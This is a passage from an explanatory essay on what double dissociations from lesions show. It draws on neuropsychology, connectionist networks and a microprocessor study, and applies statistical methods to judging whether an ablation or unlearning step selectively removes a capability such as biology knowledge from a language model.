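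Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results and thinks the only disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places modules. They did have different jobs, since one produced a first answer and the other refined it. But a researcher who named them after the tests would have mistakenly called them the abstract-word system and the concrete-word system.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler design, in which letters connected directly to 113 features of meaning and the features connected to each other. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage between letters and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every dose some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections could therefore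 cause either deficit, depending on which connections happened to go. (Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as having a deficit if it did worse on one kind of word than on the other. That is a within-system difference, so not every such pair has to be a crossover.)

A double dissociation can arise without damage in two places. Davies describes networks in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed one number after training, a multiplier on everything that flows into the hidden units (the units between input and output). Turning it down left the networks better at new items than at exceptions to the rules, and turning it up did the reverse. Shallice's proof about shared resources doesn't apply here, because both raising and lowering the multiplier can do harm.

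### Random damage to a single route

Plaut chose which connections to damage, whereas Juola and Plunkett (1998) picked them at random in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They trained a network to turn the sound of a one-syllable noun or verb into its plural or past tense. Regular words (house, houses) and irregular words (mouse, mice) all passed through the same 200 hidden units. They then made 1,065 separate lesions to one trained network, each removing a random 3% of its connections.

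Most of the damaged networks lost a moderate amount of ability. For each kind of word, the scores formed a lopsided bell curve, with a few networks doing surprisingly well and a few surprisingly badly. Scores for different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the reverse, even though every lesion was the same size.

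Juola and Plunkett compare this with a neurologist's work in an emergency ward. Most patients with head injuries have no interesting pattern of symptoms, and journals report the unusual ones. A double dissociation between two published patients may therefore show only that researchers looked through many patients.

*Stochastic Approaches to Understanding Dissociations in Inflectional Morphology* (Plunkett and Bandelow, 2006) made it possible to estimate how rare these accidents are. It describes 13,720 lesions, each removing a random 1% of the connections in a similar network. By its strictest definition, an ability was intact if the damaged network kept at least 95% of its original score, and impaired if it kept at most 50%. According to Davies, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, while only one did the reverse.

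From these counts Davies estimates that a single-route network will produce a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. To reach that figure, pick two of the lesions at random. The chance that one is among the 126 and the other is the single reverse case is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) = 252 / 188,238,400 ≈ 0.0000013.

The 2 is there because either lesion could come first. The estimate is rough because it depends on a type of lesion that occurred only once. Another 13,720 lesions might easily include none of that type, or three.

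### Choosing the lesion that looks selective

The 1.3 in a million chance applies to someone who picks two lesions without looking at the results, but someone who searches all 13,720 lesions will find 126 pairs that show a double dissociation. The chances below assume that the rates stay the same in new batches of lesions.

| How the researcher finds the pair | Chance of a double dissociation |
|---|---|
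| Picks two lesions blindly | 1.3 in a million |
| Searches 1,000 new lesions | 7% |
| Searches 13,720 new lesions | 63% |

Searching also makes the evidence much weaker. Suppose a network with two separate routes would produce the pattern in one blind pair out of a thousand. Finding it in a blind pair would then favour two routes over one by a factor of about 750. After a search of 13,720 lesions, the factor can't be more than about 1.6, because a network with a single route produces the pattern in 63% of such searches and a network with two can't produce it in more than 100%.

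Single dissociations are much easier to find. About one random lesion in 109 spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, so a researcher who tried 100 random lesions would have a 60% chance of finding at least one such lesion. If the researcher published only that lesion, readers might think the researcher had found the connections for irregular verbs.

People who ablate language models often compare many heads, neurons or layers and keep whichever set looks most selective. Suppose a team tries 200 ablations on the biology model, and each altered copy can answer a different half of all possible biology questions. On a 400-question exam, the lowest of the 200 scores would typically be about 43%. The team would choose that ablation, but on new questions it would score about 50%. So a team that selects an ablation by its scores has to retest it on questions that weren't used to select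 it.

New questions wouldn't have exposed Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions in this way, because their test covered every verb the network had learned. The one lesion that impaired regular verbs would do so again in any identical copy, and it would be a usable way to remove regular verbs from that network. But the lesion exists by chance, so it doesn't show that the network has a part for regular verbs.

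Juola and Plunkett think networks may be better evidence than patients about how mental processes break down, because researchers can lesion the same network repeatedly until they can describe the typical result. A team that reports a selective ablation can also show what is typical by reporting how many ablations it tried and all the scores.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip that ran the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, down to each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Chance played no part in the results.

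Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Other transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and one necessary only for Space Invaders form a perfect double dissociation, since disabling either one stops one game and leaves the other running. The chip is deterministic, so the result is the same every time.

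Yet the chip has no part for Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, which the game's program uses. If a lesion stops only Donkey Kong, that program depends on something in the damaged circuit that the other two games don't need. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a specialised transistor "grossly misleading" and doubt that such a finding would generalise to other games. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

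Answering exam questions involves several operations. If disabling some neurons ruins a model's biology score but spares its history score, those neurons might help it read long technical terms rather than store biology knowledge. Disabling them would then harm its chemistry score too, and the model might still answer biology questions worded in everyday language.

### Blisters, blind spots and a stuck switch

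Nick Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one athlete who gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another who gets them from putting the shot. Each can still compete in the other's event. Nearly the whole body takes part in both events, and the only difference is where the pressure falls on the hand. But someone who could see only the javelins and shots in flight might infer that the body has separate systems for the two events.

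Chater also points out that two tasks might share everything except one tiny component each. Damage to those components could make the dissociation arbitrarily extreme. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people digest both foods with the same system.

In another of his examples, the two tasks normally use the same parts. People usually stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The tasks differ only in which backup is available. Similarly, a model's history score might survive an ablation only because other parts can take over.

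Shallice gives an example, which Davies quotes, of a double dissociation in a system without separate units. One patient has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze and sees perfectly at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse. The visual system is a continuous map, with no boundary between a 9-degree system and a 15-degree system. Bullinaria suggests that if the brain lays out meanings in a similar way, local damage could cause losses in all sorts of categories. If a language model arranged its knowledge this way, an ablation might remove one topic and spare another even though there was no natural border between them.

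Double dissociations can also fail to identify parts that do exist. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that a double dissociation in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules. A circuit with a battery, a switch, a red lamp and a blue lamp shows how this can happen. If the switch sticks in one position, only the red lamp can light, and if it sticks in the other, only the blue one can. This is a double dissociation between the lamps, but both faults are in the switch they share.

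*Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* (Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues, 2018) models a double dissociation in healthy people. In an earlier experiment, a spatial distraction interfered mainly with spatial memory, and a verbal distraction interfered only with verbal memory. The model fitted these data well without the separate short-term stores that are usually used to explain them. It treats both kinds of memory alike. Each item is a list of features, and a new item erases any feature it shares with the one before. Verbal material shares more features with other verbal material than with spatial material, so each distraction mostly harms its own kind of memory. Unlearning might work in a similar way if training on virology papers mainly disturbed whatever resembled them.

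### How much evidence is left

Davies questions the title of Van Orden, Pennington and Stone's 2001 paper, *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?*, because he doesn't expect any evidence to give conclusive proof. Single systems can produce double dissociations, so a double dissociation doesn't prove that two capabilities use separate parts. To show that double dissociations are also poor evidence, critics would have to show that single systems produce them about as often as separate systems do.

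Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions supply only half of this comparison. Davies proposes random damage to a network with one route trained on regular verbs and another on irregular verbs for the other half. He doesn't assume that double dissociations would be more common in that network, and they might not be, because removing a random 1% of all the connections would usually damage both routes about equally and so might rarely disable just one.

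The number of lesions that produce each dissociation is also evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route makes one dissociation more common than the other, as in their own results, which had 126 cases of one and only one of the other, while separate routes don't imply an imbalance. A researcher who found 60 lesions of each kind would therefore have a better argument for separate routes than one who found a single pair. The argument still wouldn't be decisive, because two resources that both tasks share could also produce balanced numbers.

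Plunkett and Bandelow accept that a double dissociation is stronger evidence if the lesions don't overlap, as in Davies's example of the two-location brain. But a lack of overlap is very weak evidence when the damage is scattered. Plunkett and Bandelow's network had 58,000 connections, and each lesion removed 580 of them, so two random lesions would share only about six. Almost any two lesions would count as separate, whether the network had one route or two. Two lists of scattered neurons in a language model can differ just as easily. Separate sites are better evidence if the researchers predicted where each capability would be, for instance in particular layers.

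Bullinaria has a different objection to the random-damage experiments, which concerns network size. He and Chater found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. In a small network, one hidden unit can contribute so much to an answer that it acts almost like a module, and losing it makes scores jump unpredictably. Such large contributions were common in his network with 30 hidden units but rare in the one with 100. He estimates that a reliable simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

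Language models have far more units than any of these networks, so scattered random damage should produce fewer accidents of this kind. But size matters less if researchers remove a few components that each have a large effect. Bullinaria also found an exception in his own network of 100 hidden units. Irregular items are harder to learn, so he compensated by presenting them about 30 times as often as regular ones. He could then get a crossover by removing hidden units from one copy of the network and connections from another, in carefully chosen amounts.

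So two kinds of untargeted damage can put a network on two different curves. A team that compares its biology ablation only with randomly disabled neurons might mistake a difference in the type of damage for selectivity. The team should also compare the ablation with other untargeted damage, such as removing random weights or adding noise.

In research on reading aloud, two rival working models can account for the same double dissociation. One patient read made-up words and regular words perfectly but read only 47% of irregular words correctly. Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. The dual-route model explains this with one route that looks up whole words and another that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. In the rival "triangle" model, one route goes through meaning, and the other goes directly from spelling to sound and can also learn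 irregular words. The dispute has therefore moved to other evidence, such as patients who have lost much of their knowledge of meanings but still read irregular words correctly. Supporters of the triangle model reply that these patients relied less on meaning before their injuries. Max Coltheart, who defends the dual-route model, calls this explanation circular.

### What patterns of loss can reveal

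In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour treats a theory of the mind as a diagram of parts and connections between inputs and outputs. Brain damage deletes some of these parts and connections, leaving each patient with a profile of abilities kept and lost. Glymour asks, more generally, whether any method would eventually settle on the right diagram, whichever one is true.

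The answer is often yes if damage is all-or-nothing and every possible combination of damage eventually turns up. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, which make four abilities. If each ability has its own path, patients can lose any combination of the four. If all four pass through one central part, some combinations are impossible. For example, nobody can lose just one ability, because any damage that breaks one path also breaks another. A researcher can keep choosing the diagram of connected parts that allows every combination of losses seen so far and as few others as possible. Among the diagrams in Glymour's example, this eventually picks the right one, although the researcher can never be sure of having reached it. Even then, no pattern of losses can distinguish a single part from a chain of parts that always work together.

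The method fails if damage can be partial and some abilities need more from a part than others do. One ability may then fail alone even though all four share the central part. Glymour concludes that researchers can't tell even simple diagrams apart unless they already know which abilities need the most from each part. On his account, a double dissociation still supports the claim that ability A uses some part and ability B uses a different one, but not the claim that B can work without the part that A uses.

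Davies replies that patients' results only have to make one theory more probable than another. He and Glymour can both be right, because Glymour is asking what the patterns of loss could establish without other knowledge.

Researchers who work on models can avoid some of Glymour's difficulty, because they can disable a component completely. If they switch off a whole attention head and the history score doesn't fall, the model can pass that exam without that head. Brain injuries don't give such clear evidence. But disabling a whole head may only partly damage a larger system that includes it, and the researchers may not know which other components belong to that system.

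### Separately impaired, or separately built

Even if biology and history can be impaired separately, they may not have separate machinery. For example, blisters can stop an athlete from throwing the javelin without affecting the shot put, even though the body has no system dedicated to the javelin.

A team that wants to remove biology from its model only has to show that biology can be impaired separately. An ablation is selective if it removes the model's biology capability on new questions and in new formats while leaving the control capabilities intact. This is true whether the ablation destroyed a biology module or damaged shared parts that biology relies on more than the control capabilities do.

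The team would need evidence about which parts of the model each capability uses if it claimed to have found where the model stores its biology knowledge, or expected the same ablation to work in a differently trained model. The parts would also matter if the team wanted to remove all biology knowledge, because that would destroy history knowledge too if the two used all the same parts.

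## When does a score count as impaired, and when as spared?

A team that claims selective removal has to show that the target score is impaired and the control scores are spared. Neuropsychologists traditionally used a cutoff for both. They gave the tests to healthy people and called a patient impaired on a task if the patient's score fell below a cutoff such as the 5th percentile of healthy scores. A score below the cutoff on one task and above it on another counted as a dissociation.

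### Two scores on either side of a cutoff

A 5% cutoff lies about 1.64 standard deviations below the healthy average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Suppose a patient is 1.7 standard deviations below average on task I and 1.6 below on task II. Under this cutoff, task I counts as impaired and task II as spared, even though the two scores are almost the same.

Cutoffs can easily produce an apparent dissociation by chance. If patients' true ability lies exactly on the cutoff for both tasks, and luck affects each score separately, half of them will score below the cutoff on one task and above it on the other. Healthy people can also appear to have dissociations. If the two tests are unrelated, 9.5% of healthy people will be in the lowest 5% on exactly one of them.

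Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies*, measured these errors by simulation. The usual rule often misclassified healthy people as having a dissociation, and very often misclassified patients with equal deficits on both tasks. Crawford and Garthwaite added a requirement that the difference between the patient's two scores be unusual compared with the same difference in healthy people. This made the error rate low for healthy people and acceptable for patients with equal deficits.

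### Testing the difference

The test is simplest when both tasks use the same scale. Let x₁ and x₂ be the patient's scores, m₁ and m₂ the averages of *n* healthy people, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between the two tasks. Then

t = [(x₁ − m₁) − (x₂ − m₂)] / √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)(n + 1)/n].

The numerator is how much further the patient falls below average on one task than on the other. The denominator is the spread of that difference among healthy people, slightly enlarged because a small group gives only a rough estimate of the average. Researchers compare the ratio with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of healthy people tested. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal curve when the group is small.

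Correcting for a small control group can change whether a score counts as impaired. If we treat five healthy people as the whole population, a patient who scores two standard deviations below their average is in the lowest 2.3%. The t distribution, which corrects for the small group, puts the patient in the lowest 7.1%. In *The R package singcar*, Rittmo and McIntosh apply the same correction to a score from DF, a patient with damage to a visual area who was less prone to an illusion about weight than 28 healthy people were on average. They estimate that 4.8% of healthy people would score lower than DF, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 12.5%. DF counts as impaired by a 5% cutoff, but the interval includes values on both sides of 5%, so her true position could be above or below the cutoff.

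If the tasks use different scales, researchers first convert each score into standard deviations from the healthy average, z₁ and z₂. The size of the dissociation is then

(z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2r).

For the patient at −1.7 and −1.6, with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to −0.1, an ordinary difference. A patient at −3.0 and −0.5 would get −2.5, and only about one healthy person in eighty would show a difference that large in either direction. For a significance test with a small control group, Crawford and Garthwaite's revised version multiplies the quantity under the root by (n + 1)/n and adds terms such as 2(1 − r²)/(n − 1), which shrink as the group grows.

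Even the revised test can fail when a patient does extremely badly on both tasks. Rittmo and McIntosh cite simulations in which it wrongly found dissociations in up to 35% of cases with scores eight standard deviations below average. This happens because a small control group gives a slightly wrong estimate of each task's standard deviation. An error of 10% moves a score of −1 by about 0.1 but a score of −8 by about 0.8, and the errors for the two tasks can differ. A badly damaged language model might score that far below the original on every test.

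Crawford and Garthwaite still required the patient to be impaired on at least one task. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the difference between tasks is logically necessary. In its simulations, dropping the other requirements made real dissociations easier to detect while producing few false ones. This seems right if the claim is only that damage affected one task more than the other. A team that wants to say a control capability survived needs more evidence, because two capabilities can differ greatly even when both are badly damaged.

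### Noisy tests and correlated tests

These formulas depend heavily on the correlation *r*. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) studied how it affects the number of dissociations researchers find. They used object-naming and action-naming scores from 157 patients at a hospital in Rome, most of whom had had strokes in the left half of the brain. Other researchers had reported double dissociations between these two abilities, but in this group the correlation between the two scores was 0.84.

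If the two scores had been unrelated, about 79 patients should have been above average on one task and below average on the other, but only 20 were. A stricter rule required one score to be at least one standard deviation above average and the other at least one below. Nine or ten patients should have met it by chance, but none did. For repeating and understanding sentences, where the correlation was 0.35, three of 130 patients met the stricter rule, compared with about eight expected by chance.

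A search for one high score and one low score can therefore miss dissociations when two tasks are highly correlated, because even a modest gap between the scores is then unusual. By the formula above, a gap of 1.2 standard deviations gives a dissociation of 0.85 if the tasks are uncorrelated, but 2.1 if their correlation is 0.84. Bates and colleagues looked for patients outside the region that should contain 90% of cases given the correlation. They found ten, of whom three were worse at actions and seven were worse at objects. Some had both scores on the same side of the average, so a search for one high and one low score would have missed them.

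A low correlation can mislead in the opposite way, because it may only mean that the tests are unreliable. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, but half of the variation in each score is luck. Their correlation will be 0.5, and if scores are normally distributed, a third of people will appear to show a dissociation purely by chance, scoring above average on one test and below average on the other. Bates and colleagues could offer no statistical cure, only careful experiments, knowledge of each test's reliability, and a theory that predicts which scores should be extreme.

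They also did not think any one definition of a dissociation was right for every purpose. They suggested checking a dissociation against other evidence, such as the site of the lesion or performance on different tests of the same abilities. For the biology model, a second biology exam with different questions would be such a check.

### Living and nonliving things

Comparing two reliable tests can still mislead if one has harder questions. The best-known dispute about this concerns patients who are much worse at naming pictures of living things than pictures of objects such as tools. Many neuropsychologists took this as evidence that the brain handles knowledge of living things separately.

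In the pictures usually used to test naming, the living things tended to be less familiar than the nonliving things, with rarer names and more complicated drawings. Funnell and Sheridan (1992) and Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin (1992) found that apparent deficits for living things shrank or vanished once they matched the living and nonliving items on such properties. Their patients had mostly lost the ability to name unfamiliar things.

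Matching the pictures could even reverse which category seemed impaired. Turnbull and Laws (2000) reported a patient, SM, who did worse with living things on unmatched pictures and worse with nonliving things on matched ones. The exact size of either deficit is uncertain because SM was over 80 and the comparison group were undergraduates.

*The Living Nonliving Dissociation Is Not an Artifact* (Farah and colleagues, 1996) found that the difference between living and nonliving things remained after allowing for such properties. A few patients have more trouble with nonliving things, which the greater difficulty of living things can't explain. Hillis and Caramazza (1991) found opposite patterns in two patients, JJ and PS, who named the same pictures. This comparison is stronger than one between patients who took different tests, because PS was also tested on every picture that was hard for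 JJ.

Even with matching, we still need to know what scores are normal. Suppose healthy people name 95% of the living things in a set and 80% of the nonliving things, and a patient names 70% of each. The patient is 25 points below normal on living things but only 10 below on nonliving things, a difference that comparing the patient's two raw scores would miss. According to Laws and Sartori (2005), more than two-thirds of studies in this field made only that raw comparison. They describe how it can miss real dissociations, create false ones, and make the same patient seem impaired for living things on one task and for nonliving things on another.

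The original model's scores show what is normal for it, but equal scores before the intervention don't guarantee equally robust knowledge. A model might score 80% on both biology and history, yet give the correct history answers a probability of 95% and the correct biology answers a probability of 40%, just ahead of the alternatives. A small disturbance would then change many more of the biology answers. It would help to match the questions on the original model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and on how often each fact appears in the training data, if that is known.

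### Facts that are easier to unlearn

Some facts are harder to unlearn than others, even within the same dataset. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict which ones. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors that a model learns and then has to unlearn.

They began with trial runs of unlearning to find questions that were especially easy or hard to erase. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and kept only questions that every run selected. Then they traced the circuits for these questions in the original model. A circuit here is the set of connections between components that contributes most to an answer. This gave them one reference circuit for easy questions and one for hard questions. They scored every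 other question by comparing its circuit with these two:

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)],

where s_E is the similarity to the easy circuit and s_H the similarity to the hard one. A question that uses exactly the easy circuit scores 0, and one that uses exactly the hard circuit scores 1.

They then built new forget sets from questions with low or high scores and applied the same unlearning methods, with the same settings, to each. They measured success by how little the model's answers still overlapped with the original ones, on a scale up to 100.

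| Forget set | Success, average of four methods | Success, NPO method only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Standard set | 57.8 | 54.0 |
| Hard questions | 43.7 | 35.7 |

The choice of questions alone made a difference of 17 points on average, and 22 points for NPO, a method that trains the model away from the answers it should forget. If a biology exam happened to test facts that were easy to erase and a history exam tested harder ones, an intervention that affected both subjects equally could look selective by a similar amount. The choice of target questions can also change the control score, which measures what the model was supposed to keep. Trying to erase the hard sets lowered that score by 2.4 points more than trying to erase the standard set did.

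The difficulty score isn't a ready-made way to match exams, though. It requires trial unlearning to find the reference questions, and Cheng and colleagues note that tracing circuits can take a lot of compute. When they built the score using a different unlearning method, it correlated well with the original version (0.76), but individual questions could still score differently. Its correlation with another published measure, which estimates difficulty from how much small changes to the weights affect an answer, was −0.27, so questions that one measure rated as hard tended to be rated slightly easier by the other. Until such measures agree, it is safer to test how fragile the questions are by randomly damaging copies of the model and seeing which questions they start getting wrong first.

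### Chance, ceilings and floors

The lowest meaningful score on a multiple-choice exam is the score from guessing, which depends on the number of options. Suppose an intervention lowers a target score from 80% to 50%. If every question has two options, the model is now guessing and has lost everything the exam can measure. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so the model has fallen from 55 points above chance to 25 and kept almost half of its advantage over guessing.

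In the biology example, the model scored 31% after intervention A. On 400 four-option questions, that is 2.8 standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model is probably still answering some questions from knowledge. The model is impaired, but its score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A score of 25% wouldn't prove that either, because a model that always picks the first option will score about 25% regardless of how much knowledge it retains.

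An exam also makes a poor control if the original model scores close to chance on it. Suppose the model scores 30% on a hard chemistry exam with four options per question. Guessing alone would give about 25%, so the score can't fall much more than five points, and chemistry will seem spared after almost any damage.

A ceiling causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. If a model could answer much harder questions than the exam contains, it may lose a good deal of ability before its score drops.

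Ceilings also distort comparisons with healthy people. Suppose healthy people average 98% on an easy task, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 85% on a harder one, with a standard deviation of 6. A patient who scores 92% and 75% is four standard deviations below average on the easy task but only 1.7 below on the harder one, even though the gap in points is smaller on the easy task (6 versus 10). The standard deviation on the easy task may be small because the task is too easy to separate healthy people. For this reason, Bates and colleagues preferred to compare patients with a large group of other patients, whose scores vary more. The equivalent for a model is to compare it with copies that have different amounts of damage.

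Even when scores are well away from both chance and 100%, equal drops in score may not mean equal losses of capability. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 50% to 40% raises it by only a fifth. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using target and control exams that have the same number of answer options and similar starting scores within this middle range.

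### How many questions it takes to show sparing

In an invented example that meets those conditions, a team tests a model before and after an intervention, using an independent set of 400 questions for each score.

| | Before | After | Drop in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 50% | 30 | 23.7 to 36.3 |
| Control | 80% | 74% | 6 | 0.2 to 11.8 |
| Target drop minus control drop | | | 24 | 15.4 to 32.6 |

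The standard error of each drop is

√[p₀(1 − p₀)/400 + p₁(1 − p₁)/400],

where p₀ and p₁ are the scores before and after, written as fractions. This gives 3.2 points for the target and 3.0 for the control. The standard error of the difference between the drops is √(3.2² + 3.0²), or about 4.4 points.

The 24-point difference is more than five standard errors from zero, so the intervention clearly lowered the target score more than the control score. But the team hasn't shown that the control capability was spared. The interval for the drop in the control score runs from just above zero to nearly 12 points, so there probably was some loss. In neuropsychological terms, this looks less like a classical dissociation than a strong one, in which performance falls on both tasks but much more on one.

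With only 100 questions for each score, the same six-point drop would have an interval from −5.6 to 17.6. A team that treated "no significant drop" as "spared" would then call the control capability intact only because its test had too few questions.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing any results, the team sets a margin, the smallest change that would matter. It counts the capability as spared only if the data rule out a change that large. If the margin is five points and the concern is loss, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the drop must be below five. A full equivalence test must also rule out a gain of five points or more. In the example, the upper limit is 6 + 1.645 × 3.0, or about 10.9, so the control capability does not count as spared.

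With 400 questions for each score, even a half-point drop would fail this test, because the upper limit would be about 5.2. If the intervention did no harm, the team would need about 1,100 questions for each score to have a 90% chance of passing. The team has to fix the margin in advance, because if it saw the results first, it could choose a margin of 11 points and pass.

Testing the model on the same questions before and after the alteration usually takes fewer questions than using a different set each time. Suppose that, of 400 control questions, the altered model gets 34 wrong that it used to get right, and 10 right that it used to get wrong. The score still falls by six points, but the 95% interval narrows to between 2.8 and 9.2 because the answers that didn't change add no noise. This makes it clearer that the control capability suffered.

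### Different seeds and different prompts

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which questions the exam included, for one altered model and one way of asking them. To claim that its method is selective, the team also has to repeat the intervention with different seeds, because all 400 questions tested the result of a single run, and another run might leave the control score at 79% or at 68%.

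Repeated runs also overcome a limit on studies of single patients. Rittmo and McIntosh point out that testing a larger number of healthy people improves the estimate of normal variation but doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose people with a certain injury score two standard deviations below normal on average and vary as much as healthy people do. Even with an unlimited comparison group, a one-sided 5% test would detect the deficit in only 64% of them. A team studying a model can reduce the variation by running the intervention ten times and averaging the results.

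It can also use the difference formula with damaged copies in place of healthy people. Say that ten copies with random damage show target drops that exceed their control drops by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The intervention's difference of 24 points then gives

t = (24 − 5) / (4 × √(11/10)) ≈ 4.5,

with nine degrees of freedom. Random damage would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand times, if its effects are roughly normally distributed. The comparison is fair only if the copies were damaged about as severely as the edited model.

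The wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the answer can also change a score. A team that tries several prompts and reports only the one with the lowest target score and the highest control score will exaggerate selectivity, much as it would by trying many lesions and reporting only the most selective. It should choose the prompts before the intervention, use the same ones for every copy of the model, and report the scores for each prompt. If the control score drops by one point with one prompt and by twelve with another, an average of six and a half would hide that the model can no longer reliably use the control capability.

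## What have selective ablation experiments on language models found?

The strongest of these experiments show that disabling a thousandth of a model's neurons can badly hurt one kind of task and barely affect another, and that disabling different neurons can do the reverse. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. Eight tasks involved language (grammar and word meaning), 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and nine social reasoning (such as how someone feels). Neuroscientists link each of these domains to a different network in the human brain, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models are divided in a similar way.

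### Attribution patching

Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find out whether a neuron matters for addition, researchers can run the model on the first problem, swap in the neuron's activity from the second, and see how far the answer shifts. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

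attribution = (activity on problem 1 − activity on problem 2) × slope.

The slope is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. If a neuron's activity is 3 on the first problem and 1 on the second, and the slope is 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Replacing the 3 with the 1 should then lower the model's preference for the right answer by about 0.4, if the effect is proportional to the change in activity.

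A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and affects the model's answer. For example, many neurons may respond differently to "the keys on the table" and "the key on the table", but only some affect whether the model continues with "are" or "is".

Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Any two tasks in the same domain had about 23% of these neurons in common on average, and tasks in different domains about 6%. (The paper's own figures are 12.9% and 3.0%, because it divides the shared neurons by all the neurons in either set.)

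The researchers then ablated the neurons for one task while the model worked on a different task, replacing those neurons' activity with the values they would have had on the other problem in the pair. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Because the neurons always came from a different task than the one being tested, the results can't come from choosing neurons for their effect on the test questions.

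Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Loss from the domain's own neurons | Loss its neurons caused in other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

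The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average of 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant in either direction.

### Crossover without matched damage

These averages are enough to check for a crossover, in which each damaged system beats the other on one task. For example, ablating neurons from one of the 38 non-language tasks lowered language scores by 0.38 points on average. Even if the 20 formal reasoning tasks accounted for all of that loss, ablating their neurons lowered language scores by only about 0.7 points on average. By the same reasoning, ablating language neurons lowered formal reasoning scores by at most 0.9 points. So a model with its language neurons ablated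 is at least 19 points worse at language, and at least 31 points better at formal reasoning, than a model with its formal reasoning neurons ablated.

This assumes that no group of neurons raised the average score when ablated. On that assumption, physical reasoning also crosses over with both language and formal reasoning, and damage to one shared resource can't explain any of the three results. The comparison between physical and social reasoning is less clear. If ablating physical neurons caused all the cross-domain loss in social reasoning, it lowered the social score by about 15 points, more than the 7.9 points lost from ablating social neurons.

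Each lesion removed the same number of neurons, but scores fell by 32 points in one domain and 8 in another. A crossover can be shown without equal damage, but ranking the domains by selectivity requires it. Han and colleagues call language neurons the most selective, which could partly reflect how well the other tasks withstand light damage. The study didn't ablate random neurons, which would have shown whether this was so.

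For one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also varied the dose. The losses here are averages over the four domains.

| Share of neurons ablated | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

As the dose rose from 0.1% to 5%, the accuracy loss in the same domain roughly doubled, while the loss in other domains grew eightfold. The models' accuracy had started above 80% on average, so even a 43-point loss did not remove the capability. Eliminating a capability with this method would require a dose at which selectivity is already poor.

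### Swapping is not removing

Swapping in activity from the other problem removes information but also supplies the wrong information, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with two other kinds of ablation, setting the same neurons to their average activity or to zero.

| Loss in the same domain | Swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
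|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

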